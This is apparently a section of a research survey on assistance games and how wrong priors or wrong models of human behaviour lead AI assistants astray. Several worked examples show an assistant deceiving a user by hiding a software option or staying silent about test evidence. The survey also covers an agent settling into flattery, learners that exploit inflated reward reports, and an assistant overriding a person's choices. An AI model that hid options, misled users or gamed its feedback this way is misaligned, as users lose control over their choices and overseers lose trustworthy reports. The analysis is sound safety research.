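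Several groups have studied clarifying questions. *IntentRL* (2026) and *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) train language models to question a user whose intent is hidden, and the second scores the final answer against a known correct one. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define a conversational assistance game and build an assistant that plays it without further training. The assistant uses a language model to list what the user might want and to score how well each possibility fits the conversation. Before asking a question, it simulates the user's answers, updates its scores and estimates how much better it could then act. In household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

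This assistant could also predict answers correctly but misinterpret them, because it simulates the user's answer in one step and scores her possible intents in another. If the simulated user agreed with whatever a question suggested, and the scoring step treated her agreement as evidence of her intent, the assistant would overrate leading questions. It would then be more likely to ask them, because it picks the highest-rated of several candidate questions. The reported measures, task success and the number of questions, would not show whether this happens. One remedy would be to simulate each answer from a particular intent, as the method already does, and then rate the resulting action by that same intent instead of by the updated scores. Agreement that the simulated user would have given anyway would then not raise a leading question's rating.

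## A wrong prior about goals, or about how the human communicates

An assistant has a reason to ask questions only if it thinks it has something to learn. If its prior makes it confident about what people want, it may withhold options from them instead of asking.

### Hiding the old version

Suppose a person wants either the old version of a program or the new one. Getting the version she wants is worth 1, and getting the other is worth 0. When she sees both, she picks the wrong one 15% of the time. The assistant knows her error rate and is 90% sure that she wants the new version. Showing her both has an expected value of 0.85. Hiding the old one, so that she can install only the new one, has an expected value of 0.90, so the assistant hides it.

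If half of people actually want the old version, hiding it earns 0.50, while showing both would still have earned 0.85. The assistant expected hiding it to earn 0.05 more than showing both, but it earns 0.35 less.

The assistant hides the old version if its confidence in the new one is higher than the person's reliability, which here is 85%. Someone who never made mistakes would get 1 from seeing both, so no prior could make hiding look better. A small error in the prior may also do no harm. If 87% of people wanted the new version, hiding the old one would still be the better choice.

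A person who takes the list at face value now believes that the old version doesn't exist. Most people probably would, since listeners routinely assume that speakers are being informative enough, according to *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*. The plan depends on this belief, because if she knew about the old version, she could ask for it and would again face a 15% chance of choosing wrongly. Hiding the old version is therefore deception, whether or not the prior is right. Because she makes mistakes, hiding it looks worthwhile even to an assistant that models her correctly. The deception would then help on average, but it does harm when the prior is wrong.

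The assistant that removed incompatible software versions from the list gave the user some information, because the remaining versions would all work. The assistant in this case knows nothing about the versions that she doesn't, so shortening the list only takes information away from her.

The assistant hides the old version partly because the example gives it only two options. Suppose it could instead put the old version behind a link, which 60% of the people who want that version would find and nobody else would use. The link would be worth 0.96 under the assistant's prior and 0.80 if half of people want the old version. It beats hiding under any prior that leaves some chance that the human wants the old version.

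Current assistants keep notes about their users, which can work like a prior. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference for short answers led language models to leave out information that was critical to a decision. This happened whether the user had stated the preference, the model had inferred it or a web page had planted it. One model, GLM-5.3 Flash, saved a note about brevity in 45% of control conversations, in which the user had asked for a single two-line summary. In most cases, the user got no indication that an answer had left something out. Short answers can still include critical information. In a scenario about a generator, a Gemini model fitted the safety warning into 23 words.

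### Sharing a goal but not an opinion

An assistant's prior also covers facts about the world. If that prior differs from the human's, the assistant can have a reason to withhold evidence, even from someone who never errs. Suppose a woman wants whichever of two programs runs faster on her machine. She thinks there is a 60% chance that program A is faster, and the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance. The assistant then runs a test that is right 70% of the time, and the test favors program B.

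By Bayes' rule, the assistant's confidence in A falls to 79%, and hers would fall to 39% if she saw the result. She would then pick B, which the assistant thinks is probably wrong. If it says nothing, she will pick A, so it stays silent, although it wants exactly what she wants. If her prior was the better one, its silence has cut her chance of getting the faster program from 61% to 39%. Theorem 4.5, under which an assistant with a free channel never needs to interfere, doesn't apply here because it assumes that both players have the same prior.

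Economists have studied this problem with human advisers. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, show that an adviser who shares a decision-maker's preferences but not her opinion will disclose information strategically. But they also find that a larger difference of opinion gives the adviser more reason to gather information.

A wrong prior can affect obedience as well as disclosure. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* identifies a wrong prior as one reason an assistant might not accept being shut down.

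### Literal and pedagogic humans

Even with a reasonable prior, the assistant can misjudge how much a person is trying to tell it. A literal human does whatever serves her goal best, as if nobody were learning from her. A pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach her goal to a robot that assumes she is literal. The woman with the office supplies was pedagogic when she made one paperclip and one staple. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot, which some papers call pragmatic, assumes she is pedagogic.

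*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) used a simulated kitchen to make an early case for pedagogic robots. In one scenario, a human wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. She waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A pedagogic robot infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and it helps her make soup. A literal robot sees the same actions and fails. With four recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), the pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the human ignored what the robot would learn from her actions and the robot assumed that she did.

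In those simulations, the robot's model of the human was correct. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the model is wrong. In their example, a robot watches a person walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it isn't, the person takes the pavement. If it is, a literal human takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show the robot that it's allowed.

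Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot lowers its belief that grass is allowed to one third, and a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero. To see what this costs, suppose the robot can then take a shortcut across the grass, which is worth 3 if grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't. The literal robot always takes the shortcut, and the pedagogic robot takes it only if she walked on the grass:

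| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the payoffs come in the same order in every game where the players share a reward:

pedagogic pair ≥ literal robot with pedagogic human ≥ literal pair ≥ pedagogic robot with literal human

The proof takes three steps. A pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal one can't help. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, because she has adapted to that robot. Finally, a literal robot is the best response to a literal human. The proof doesn't require the human to be rational, only that her attempt to teach doesn't make the outcome worse.

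They conclude that a robot that doesn't know which kind of human it has is safer assuming the human is literal. The theorem supports this less firmly than it seems to, because it compares payoffs rather than how much each wrong assumption loses relative to the right one. In the table, treating a literal human as pedagogic loses 0.25, while treating a pedagogic human as literal loses 0.5. If more than a third of people are pedagogic, the robot that assumes a pedagogic human gets a higher average payoff.

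### What people do when they try to teach

Milli and Dragan's evidence from real people raises more doubt about pedagogic robots. They reused data from *Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 study by Ho, Littman and colleagues. Sixty people recruited online moved around a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colors, and each color was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that a learner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. These teachers tended to visit several safe colors and to loop over safe tiles.

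Each robot then estimated the reward function from these paths. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. With people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot had done better in simulations, where the teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly.

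Part of the explanation is that not everyone who was asked to teach taught the way the pedagogic model assumes. That model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

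Giving the robot a model that mixed the two kinds of behavior predicted people much better but did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small example that has two goals, three actions and nine observations. One human model makes the observed actions four times as likely as the other does, yet it gives the true goals a lower joint probability, 0.125 against 0.148. (The paper prints a smaller number in place of 0.148, which would reverse the result, but its own tables give 0.148.)

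The example depends on a wrong prior. The model that predicts behavior better matches the frequencies in the data exactly, but the calculation assumes the two goals are equally common. In fact, six of the nine observations come from people with the second goal. With the correct prior, the same model is also better at inferring goals, by 0.148 to 0.128. So an error in the prior can make a worse model of behavior look like an improvement, and designers who tune the human model to infer the right goals may only be compensating for that error.

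### A belief that cannot rise far enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the second of whom also led the kitchen study, defend pedagogic robots with a case in which a literal robot can't be corrected. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes, starting from a stack of two blocks. The human adds one block, and then the robot adds one. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores -1.

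The robot assumes that the human acts as if she were alone and makes no mistakes. If she wants the wide shape, she must put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she can start with either block, so she puts it at the side half the time. When the robot sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape therefore rises from b to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

If b is 1/4, this is 0.4. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain she wants the tall shape and adds the block at the side. A human who wants the wide shape gets the tall one whatever she does, and the same is true for any prior below 1/3. Assuming she is more rational can't raise the limit, since the formula already assumes she never errs.

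The limit is right if the prior is right and people do act as if they were alone, since 40% of those who put a block at the side will then want the wide shape. The problem is that even someone who knows how the robot works can't give it any more information.

### Reasoning one level further

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that reasons one level further. It imagines a human trying to get the best result from a literal robot, which usually does what looks best to it but sometimes makes a mistake. With b = 1/4 and β = 1 for the imagined robot, that robot puts its block at the side 40% of the time after the human has put hers there, and on top 12% of the time after she has put hers on top.

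The human's two options are then worth:

| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start with the top block, which she wouldn't have if she were alone. Each goal has its own best action, so the real robot can infer from a block at the side that the person wants the wide shape, and put its own block there too.

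The slips are essential because if the imagined robot never slipped, it would complete the tall shape in every case. Both of her options would then be worth the same, and her choice would carry no signal. If the robot slips very rarely, one option is worth only slightly more than the other, and only an extremely careful human will act on the difference.

Their guarantee is that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal policy pair if no two goals share a best signal and the human gives up nothing to send the signal. An algorithm can quickly check both conditions and reports failure if either doesn't hold. The office supplies example would fail the second condition, because the woman gave up 0.04 to make one of each. For the assistant to be completely certain after one block, the human must also make no mistakes.

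The results are numerical, with no human participants. Across a range of priors b, as the human became more rational, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape leveled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pedagogic robot's approached certainty. Under the paper's formulas, with a prior of 1/4, a block at the side raises the pedagogic robot's belief to 40% if the human has β = 1, 55% if β = 2 and 86% if β = 5. So a fairly error-prone human could still end up with the wrong shape.

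In reply to Milli and Dragan, they argue that a pedagogic robot responds more to what the human does, and so gives her more control, even if its model of her is wrong. Their reward tables make it possible to check this. Here both robots have a prior of 1/4 for the wide shape, but the share of people who actually want it varies, and nobody makes mistakes:

| Share who want the wide shape | Literal robot, either kind of human | Pedagogic robot, literal human | Pedagogic robot, pedagogic human |
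|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |

When the prior is right, the literal robot does better with literal people, as Milli and Dragan's theorem requires. When more than a third of people want the wide shape, the pedagogic robot does better even though it misreads them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the literal robot responds optimally to a literal human, because a robot with a wrong prior doesn't. In this game, the literal robot is the safer choice if the designers trust their prior but not their account of how people communicate. The pedagogic robot is safer if the reverse is true.

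The point about control also holds here. A literal person who wants the tall shape and gets the wide one can learn to start with the top block next time, but someone who wants the wide shape from a literal robot with this prior can't learn anything that would help. The reply has not been tested on people, though, and on Milli and Dragan's grid even people who were trying to teach did not behave as the pedagogic model predicts. Their robots started with a uniform prior over all eight reward functions, so the experiment did not test the lopsided priors that favor a pedagogic robot.

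### Telling one kind of person from another

An assistant that could tell how each person communicates would not have to make the same assumption about everyone. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. The models built block structures from instructions that sometimes left out a color or a number. One speaker left out only what the context made clear. When the other speaker left something out, the obvious guess was wrong in 8 cases out of 12.

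A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. Asking therefore scores better on average when a guess has less than a 75% chance of being right, so a model should guess with the reliable speaker and ask the unreliable one. GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost no questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each about 12, or roughly one for every incomplete instruction, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked the reliable speaker 8.5 and the unreliable one 9.5. In a separate test where the models rated their own confidence, GPT-5.1 and Gemini were noticeably less confident with the unreliable speaker, but this difference did not affect their decisions about whether to ask. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

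### From misreading to withholding

In the kitchen, on the grid and in the block-building games, the assistant can't hide anything because it has no control over what the human sees. The results therefore concern mistakes, such as a literal robot misunderstanding the human and building the wrong shape, and don't test whether the assistant would mislead her.

Misreading the human can still lead to dishonesty if the assistant later decides what to show. Suppose half of people want the old version of the program and half want the new one. On a person's first visit, the installer preselects a version at random, and many people accept it, so only 70% get the one they want. The assistant sees her install the new version and treats this as a deliberate demonstration, which it assumes is right 95% of the time. On her next visit, she would choose for herself and be right 85% of the time, but the assistant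 hides the old version. It expects this to earn 0.95 on average, but it earns 0.70. If she trusts the list, she will think the old version, which she may have wanted, no longer exists.

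## How much error the results tolerate and whether learning corrects it

The installer that hid the old version had a very inaccurate model of what people's choices meant. Smaller errors should do less harm, and a simple bound shows how much less.

Suppose a game lasts T steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The assistant has the right prior, and its model's probabilities for the human's next action are never off by more than ε in total variation, which is the largest gap between the model's probability for any set of actions and the true probability. For example, if someone takes coffee 70% of the time and tea otherwise, a model that puts coffee at 73% is off by 0.03.

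Now let the same assistant policy play twice, once with the real human and once with the modeled one. One can pair the two games so that, as long as they have been identical so far, they diverge at the next step with probability at most ε. By step t the human has acted t times, so the games have diverged with probability at most tε. The rewards are equal until then and differ by at most 1 afterwards. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most tε, and the policy's total value is off by at most

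ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

The assistant might undervalue an honest policy by this much and overvalue a dishonest one by the same amount. The honest policy is therefore sure to stay best only if its true lead is more than twice the bound, or εT(T + 1). With an error of 1%, that requires:

| Steps | Highest possible total reward | Lead that honesty needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.1 |
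| 30 | 30 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 101 |

At 100 steps the bound guarantees nothing, because no lead can be that large. In general, it is useless over T steps once the error ε reaches 1/(T + 1). The simulated human in Minecraft needed about 200 building actions for a house, so the error would have to be below 0.5% for the bound to guarantee anything, and no model of people is likely to be that accurate.

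A better proof could not tighten the bound much. If a single mistake by the human ends all further reward, and the assistant wrongly assumes she never makes one, a true error rate of 1% lowers expected reward over ten steps by 0.53, close to the bound of 0.55. The bound would shrink to εT if her actions had no lasting effects, but they always do when the assistant learns from them.

The error has to be small for each goal separately. The assistant that correctly predicted every client's answer to the leading question made no error about clients as a whole, but the model it used to interpret those answers was wrong about every client who wanted D. The error must also be small for actions the assistant has never tried, because it compares those too. Designers who tested a human model only on neutral questions could find no errors and still not know how it does on leading ones.

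### When honesty has no lead

The logging example tolerates some error. The human makes one decision and the payoffs run from −2 to 1, so each value is off by at most 3ε. Logging leads by 0.5, so it remains the best choice for errors below 8%. If the installation worked 90% of the time, the lead would be only 0.2 and the limit about 3%.

The theorems of Emmons and colleagues don't guarantee that an honest pair does better than one with interference, since the two may tie. For example, when running the experiment after a failed installation carries no penalty, logging and installing silently both earn 0.5. If the assistant wrongly believes that the human will misread a success message as a failure 1% of the time and then not run the experiment, it values logging at only 0.495 and installs silently. If it instead wrongly believes that she sometimes forgets the experiment unless a message reminds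 her, it switches the log on. Similarly, a perfectly rational user earns 4 with either the manual or the summary, but an assistant that models the user with any large but finite β prefers the summary.

The human loses no reward from a broken tie, and in general an assistant with a small error picks a policy that is worse than the best by at most twice the bound on that error. The loss in honesty has no such limit. The silent assistant earns the same reward as the open one would have, but the human no longer knows whether her software was installed.

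Designers could give the assistant a bonus for not interfering. The bonus would have to exceed twice the bound to be sure of outweighing the model's errors, and that is a lot in a long game. In the software list example, a bonus above 0.47 would also stop the assistant from hiding the incompatible versions, and hiding them is the only way it can help.

### Why behavior alone cannot measure the error

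Using the bound requires knowing how people with each goal behave. Mindermann and Armstrong show why observation can't provide that knowledge. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns the person's goals into actions, including any biases. Any reward function can fit any behavior when paired with a suitable planner.

Assuming that the simplest explanation of the human's behavior is right doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are very simple. She could be perfectly rational and value doing exactly what she does, have no goals at all, or be perfectly anti-rational and hate everything she does. Reversing every goal and bias in a sensible account that fits her behavior also produces another account that fits and is about as simple. An assistant that can't rule any of these out risks at least half the largest possible loss, whatever it does.

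Their example is a poker hand. Alice has a full house and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. If Alice judges by the odds, she expects to win, so calling means she wants the money. But if she goes by Bob's confidence, she expects to lose, and calling means she wants to flatter him by letting him win. Her call is therefore evidence for opposite goals, depending on how she judged her chances.

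People still interpret each other fairly well. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, and that designers will have to build such assumptions in. They also warn that even the right assumptions would not make an assistant deferential. If a person's choices are not the best ones by her own standards, an assistant that could override them would gain by doing so, and their framework has no term for her self-determination.

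### Harmless and harmful errors

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the assumed model of human behavior still lead to the right goal when the learner has unlimited data. A Boltzmann model with the wrong β does no harm because the error scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. If the learner only needs to know which plan is best, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action some of the time and the best ones most often. A model that assumes people always choose optimally tolerates no error.

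The wrong β did matter when the assistant chose between the manual and the summary, because the assistant already knew what the flags were worth and couldn't make up for the wrong β by rescaling the rewards. What the assistant uses its model for also matters with the user who slips 2% of the time whatever the stakes. An assistant with a Boltzmann model can learn from her choices what she likes best, but it will still mispredict how often she errs, which is why it hid the manual.

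A wrong β is also harmless only if the true β is the same for every choice. Suppose a guest prefers coffee to tea by 1 unit and cocoa to tea by 2. She compares coffee with tea at β = 1, but compares cocoa, which she rarely drinks, with tea at β = 0.25. She picks coffee over tea 73% of the time and cocoa over tea 62% of the time. An assistant that assumes β = 1 throughout will conclude that she likes coffee better than cocoa.

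Errors about how much people discount the future are worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). They prove that, for the standard models, any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which means the two rankings are almost unrelated. The same is true of errors about how actions change the world.

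Suppose a woman can have X now or something worth 100 tomorrow. Her discount factor is 0.90, so waiting is worth 90 to her, and X is worth 89.5. The assistant can tell from how often she waits that she prefers waiting by 0.5. But it assumes a discount factor of 0.91, so it values waiting at 91 and X at 90.5. If it later has to choose for her between X and something worth 90, both available now, it wrongly picks X, which is worth only 89.5 to her. If tomorrow's option were worth 1,000 instead, the same error in the discount factor would shift its estimate of X by 10.

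If the assistant uses the same wrong discount factor to infer its user's goal and to act on it, the two errors cancel as long as it only repeats the choice it watched. They cause harm when it applies the inferred goal to a new choice, and a useful assistant will face many choices it has never seen its user make.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in predicted behavior can lead to the largest possible error in the inferred reward, for any model in which behavior varies continuously with the reward. If someone chooses coffee over tea 51% of the time and the model is off by two percentage points, the assistant may conclude that she prefers tea, which is as wrong as it could be on their scale. If she is nearly indifferent, she loses almost nothing, so the error is small when measured by the value of the assistant's policy. The larger danger is that she cares a great deal but chooses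 carelessly, which would produce the same behavior.

### When better models give better goals

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, but starts with a similar warning. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, it is possible to construct a human whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose goal the learner gets badly wrong. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with one extreme goal pick numbers in one tiny interval far more often than the model predicts. Because the interval is so small, this barely affects the accuracy of the model's overall predictions. But if the one number the learner sees falls inside the interval, the learner fails to recognize it as overwhelming evidence of the extreme goal.

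They consider such a person unlikely, because her quirk has to fall exactly on the actions in the data. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average model error

The model error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constant c describes how sharply the person's choices distinguish one θ from another. Roughly, the condition rules out actions that become less likely as θ rises and then more likely again.

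When c is smaller, the same model error allows a larger error in the inferred preference. Let θ be how much a guest prefers coffee to tea, with β = 1. If the preference is never stronger than 1 unit, c is about 0.2. A model error of 0.01, roughly that of predicting 67% when the truth is 73%, then allows a typical error of about 0.3 units. If preferences can be as strong as 5 units, c falls to 0.007, and the same model error allows 1.7 units. The allowed error grows because someone with a strong preference nearly always makes the same choice, which gives little information about how strong the preference is.

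Hong and colleagues tested the prediction on small grids and on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Ten people played the game and tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of models ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The learner inferred where the player was trying to land more accurately as the model got closer to the imitation. In each of these experiments, the learner had to infer only one unknown number, while a real person's goals involve many more.

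Skalse and Abate object that the distance Hong and colleagues use can be tiny even between rewards with opposite rankings, that real data usually fit many rewards equally well, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge versions of all these points and give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails. The two sets of results are compatible. A better human model will often give a better estimate of the goal, but designers can't count on that without checking what else would fit the same behavior.

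### Options the person never had

An assistant can know how reliably someone chooses and still be wrong about which options she had noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed a cheaper packet that holds more. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

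Some errors of this kind cancel out. If a person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, the harm from assuming they had the first set when they had the second equals the benefit from the reverse mistake. When both mistakes are equally likely, the average effect is zero.

The robot does worst when the person lacked the best option and also had options that the robot doesn't know about. In simulations on a grid with lava, this combination reduced the robot's reward by 2.06 on average compared with correct inference, and by 24.7 in the worst of 24 trials. When the robot knew all the person's real options but imagined extra ones, the average reduction was 0.23. The difference comes from cases where the person's choice is the worst on the robot's list. Suppose all her real options were long routes through lava and she took the least bad. If the robot thinks her only other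 options were shorter and safer, it concludes that she likes long walks and lava. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring toward assuming that people had more options than they really did, rather than fewer.

An assistant that hides options can cause this error in its successors. If it hides the old version of a program, everyone installs the new one. Suppose users who see both versions choose the one they prefer 85% of the time. A later assistant is given this rate and the installation records, and it wrongly assumes that the users saw both versions. Two installations by the same person raise its confidence that she prefers the new version from 50% to 97%.

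### A wrong model that survives its own data

Experience may not expose a bad model of the human. Under fairly general conditions, a Bayesian learner settles on whichever of its hypotheses best fits the data. But the data depend on what the learner does, and if none of its hypotheses is true, the one it settles on may fit only the situations it keeps creating.

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe this with the Berk–Nash equilibrium, an idea from economics. An action is in equilibrium if it is the best action according to the beliefs that its own results support. In their main example, an agent that wants approval can flatter a user or be honest. Its model has one parameter, θ. It believes that flattery wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a user who approves of both.

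Suppose users in fact approve of honest answers 80% of the time and flattering ones 60% of the time. An agent that always flatters sees 60% approval, concludes that honesty would get 40%, and keeps flattering. An agent that always tells the truth sees 80%, concludes that flattery would get 20%, and stays honest. An agent that does some of each will come to prefer flattery if it flatters more than 75% of the time. If the approval rates were 40% for honesty and 30% for flattery, the agent would keep switching between the two. An honest agent would expect 60% from flattery and switch, then see 30%, expect 70% from honesty, and switch back.

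With this model, honesty is the only lasting outcome if users approve of it more than half the time and of flattery less than half the time. With a correct model, honesty would only need more approval than flattery. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models matched their predictions. They conclude that designers should work on what agents can believe as well as what they are rewarded for. However, an agent could easily escape the trap in the example by estimating the two approval rates separately and occasionally trying both kinds of answer. It would soon learn that users approve of honesty more often.

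That agent seeks approval, but an assistant in an assistance game can get stuck in a similar way. The assistant that hid the old version did so because it was 90% sure people wanted the new one. Suppose it serves many people in turn, and half of them want the old version. They all install the new one because they have no alternative. The assistant knows that their choices are no evidence of what they want, so its prior never changes. It keeps losing 0.35 per person even though its reasoning and its model of how people choose are both correct.

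The assistant would correct its error if it had a little doubt about its model of people and planned ahead. Suppose it assigns a 10% chance to people being evenly split between the two versions and a 90% chance to 90% of them wanting the new one. If it considers only the next person, it still hides the old version, because it values hiding at 0.86 and showing both at 0.85. By its own estimate, it would lose only 0.2 in total by showing both versions to twenty people. If ten of them chose the old version, the odds of an even split would rise by a factor of 43, and the assistant would stop hiding it. The experiment is worthwhile if the assistant expects to serve more than about ten others.

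This works because the assistant's hypotheses include the truth and one of its actions can reveal it. Neither condition held for the assistant that couldn't tell, after a leading question, whether a client was suggestible or really wanted E, since both kinds of client give the same answers forever.

### Learning from rewards the assistant can see

Evidence other than behavior, such as the reward itself, could break such ties. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the assistant sees the reward at the end of each round. It keeps a separate record for each action the human might take, tries different responses, and favors those that have earned high rewards, while staying ready to adapt if her behavior changes. It needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives. It has no prior over goals and no β, so it has no model of the human that could be misspecified.

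The guarantee concerns regret, defined as

(1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (reward earned)

Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, and halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code she can use to signal a new policy, regret grows only as √T, and halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds. The target is modest, since the long-run guarantee is 0.57 per round if the best pair would earn 0.9.

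The human's preferences may vary from round to round, but they must not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. If an adversary could choose them in response to past play, then in some games with only two human actions, any pair of learners would fall at least one sixth of a unit per round short of the best fixed pair. An assistant that manipulates people into wanting something else violates this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The assistant in this game also has no private information and cannot hide anything. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of an assistant with private information, where hiding things can be the best policy.

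The proof also takes the reward as given, but a real assistant would have to get it from a user's rating, a test or a sensor. If these reports are off by at most δ, the same proof gives a guarantee that is weaker by up to 2δ per round, and this extra error doesn't shrink with time. The errors are also unlikely to be random, because a learner that favors actions with high reported rewards will find the ones whose reports are inflated, as RLHF does when the people giving feedback can be fooled.

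The visible reward solves one problem, but it has the assistant learn from reports, so the assistant can again gain by misleading whoever makes them.

Random audits would partly solve this problem. Suppose someone checks 5% of rounds thoroughly, and the assistant can't tell in advance which ones. If the assistant counts each audited reward twenty times and ignores the other rounds, its estimates are right on average, but they are much noisier and its regret could be up to twenty times as large. This works for bookings and programs, where an auditor can find out what happened. It is less useful when only the user knows whether the outcome was good, because the assistant might mislead her.

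### Helping without inferring a goal

Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant to empower its users without inferring their goals. Empowerment is commonly defined as how much a person's actions can determine what happens next, measured in bits. A user who can choose between two versions of a program has 1 bit, but she has none if the assistant hides one of them. An assistant that maximized this quantity would show both, whatever it believed about her preferences or her error rate, so a wrong prior or a wrong β couldn't cause it to hide one.

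Empowerment would also leave people with choices they handle badly. In the simulation, when the assistant shows all five products instead of hiding the best number of them, a user who picks at random loses 0.208 on average, while a user who always picks the highest quality she can see loses only 0.019. Empowerment protects people from an assistant that underestimates them, but it gives up the help that an accurate assistant could provide.

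Empowering the human does less for honesty than one might hope. In the logging example, she can run the experiment or not, so she has 1 bit of empowerment with or without the log. On the compute cluster, each click selects one of two machines even when the display is false, so she still has 1 bit. The empowering assistant has no motive to fake the choice, because it doesn't need to know which type of node she prefers. But if the false display were slightly easier to produce, the empowerment measure would not count against it.

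Designers could measure her control by counting only the results she can bring about on purpose. The log would then matter, because without it she can't choose to run the experiment only when it will succeed. The false display would also reduce her control over which brand of processor she gets. But to calculate her control this way, the assistant has to know what she has seen and what she believes about it. If it assumes she has read a log she never opened, it will overestimate her control and have no reason to tell her what the log contains.
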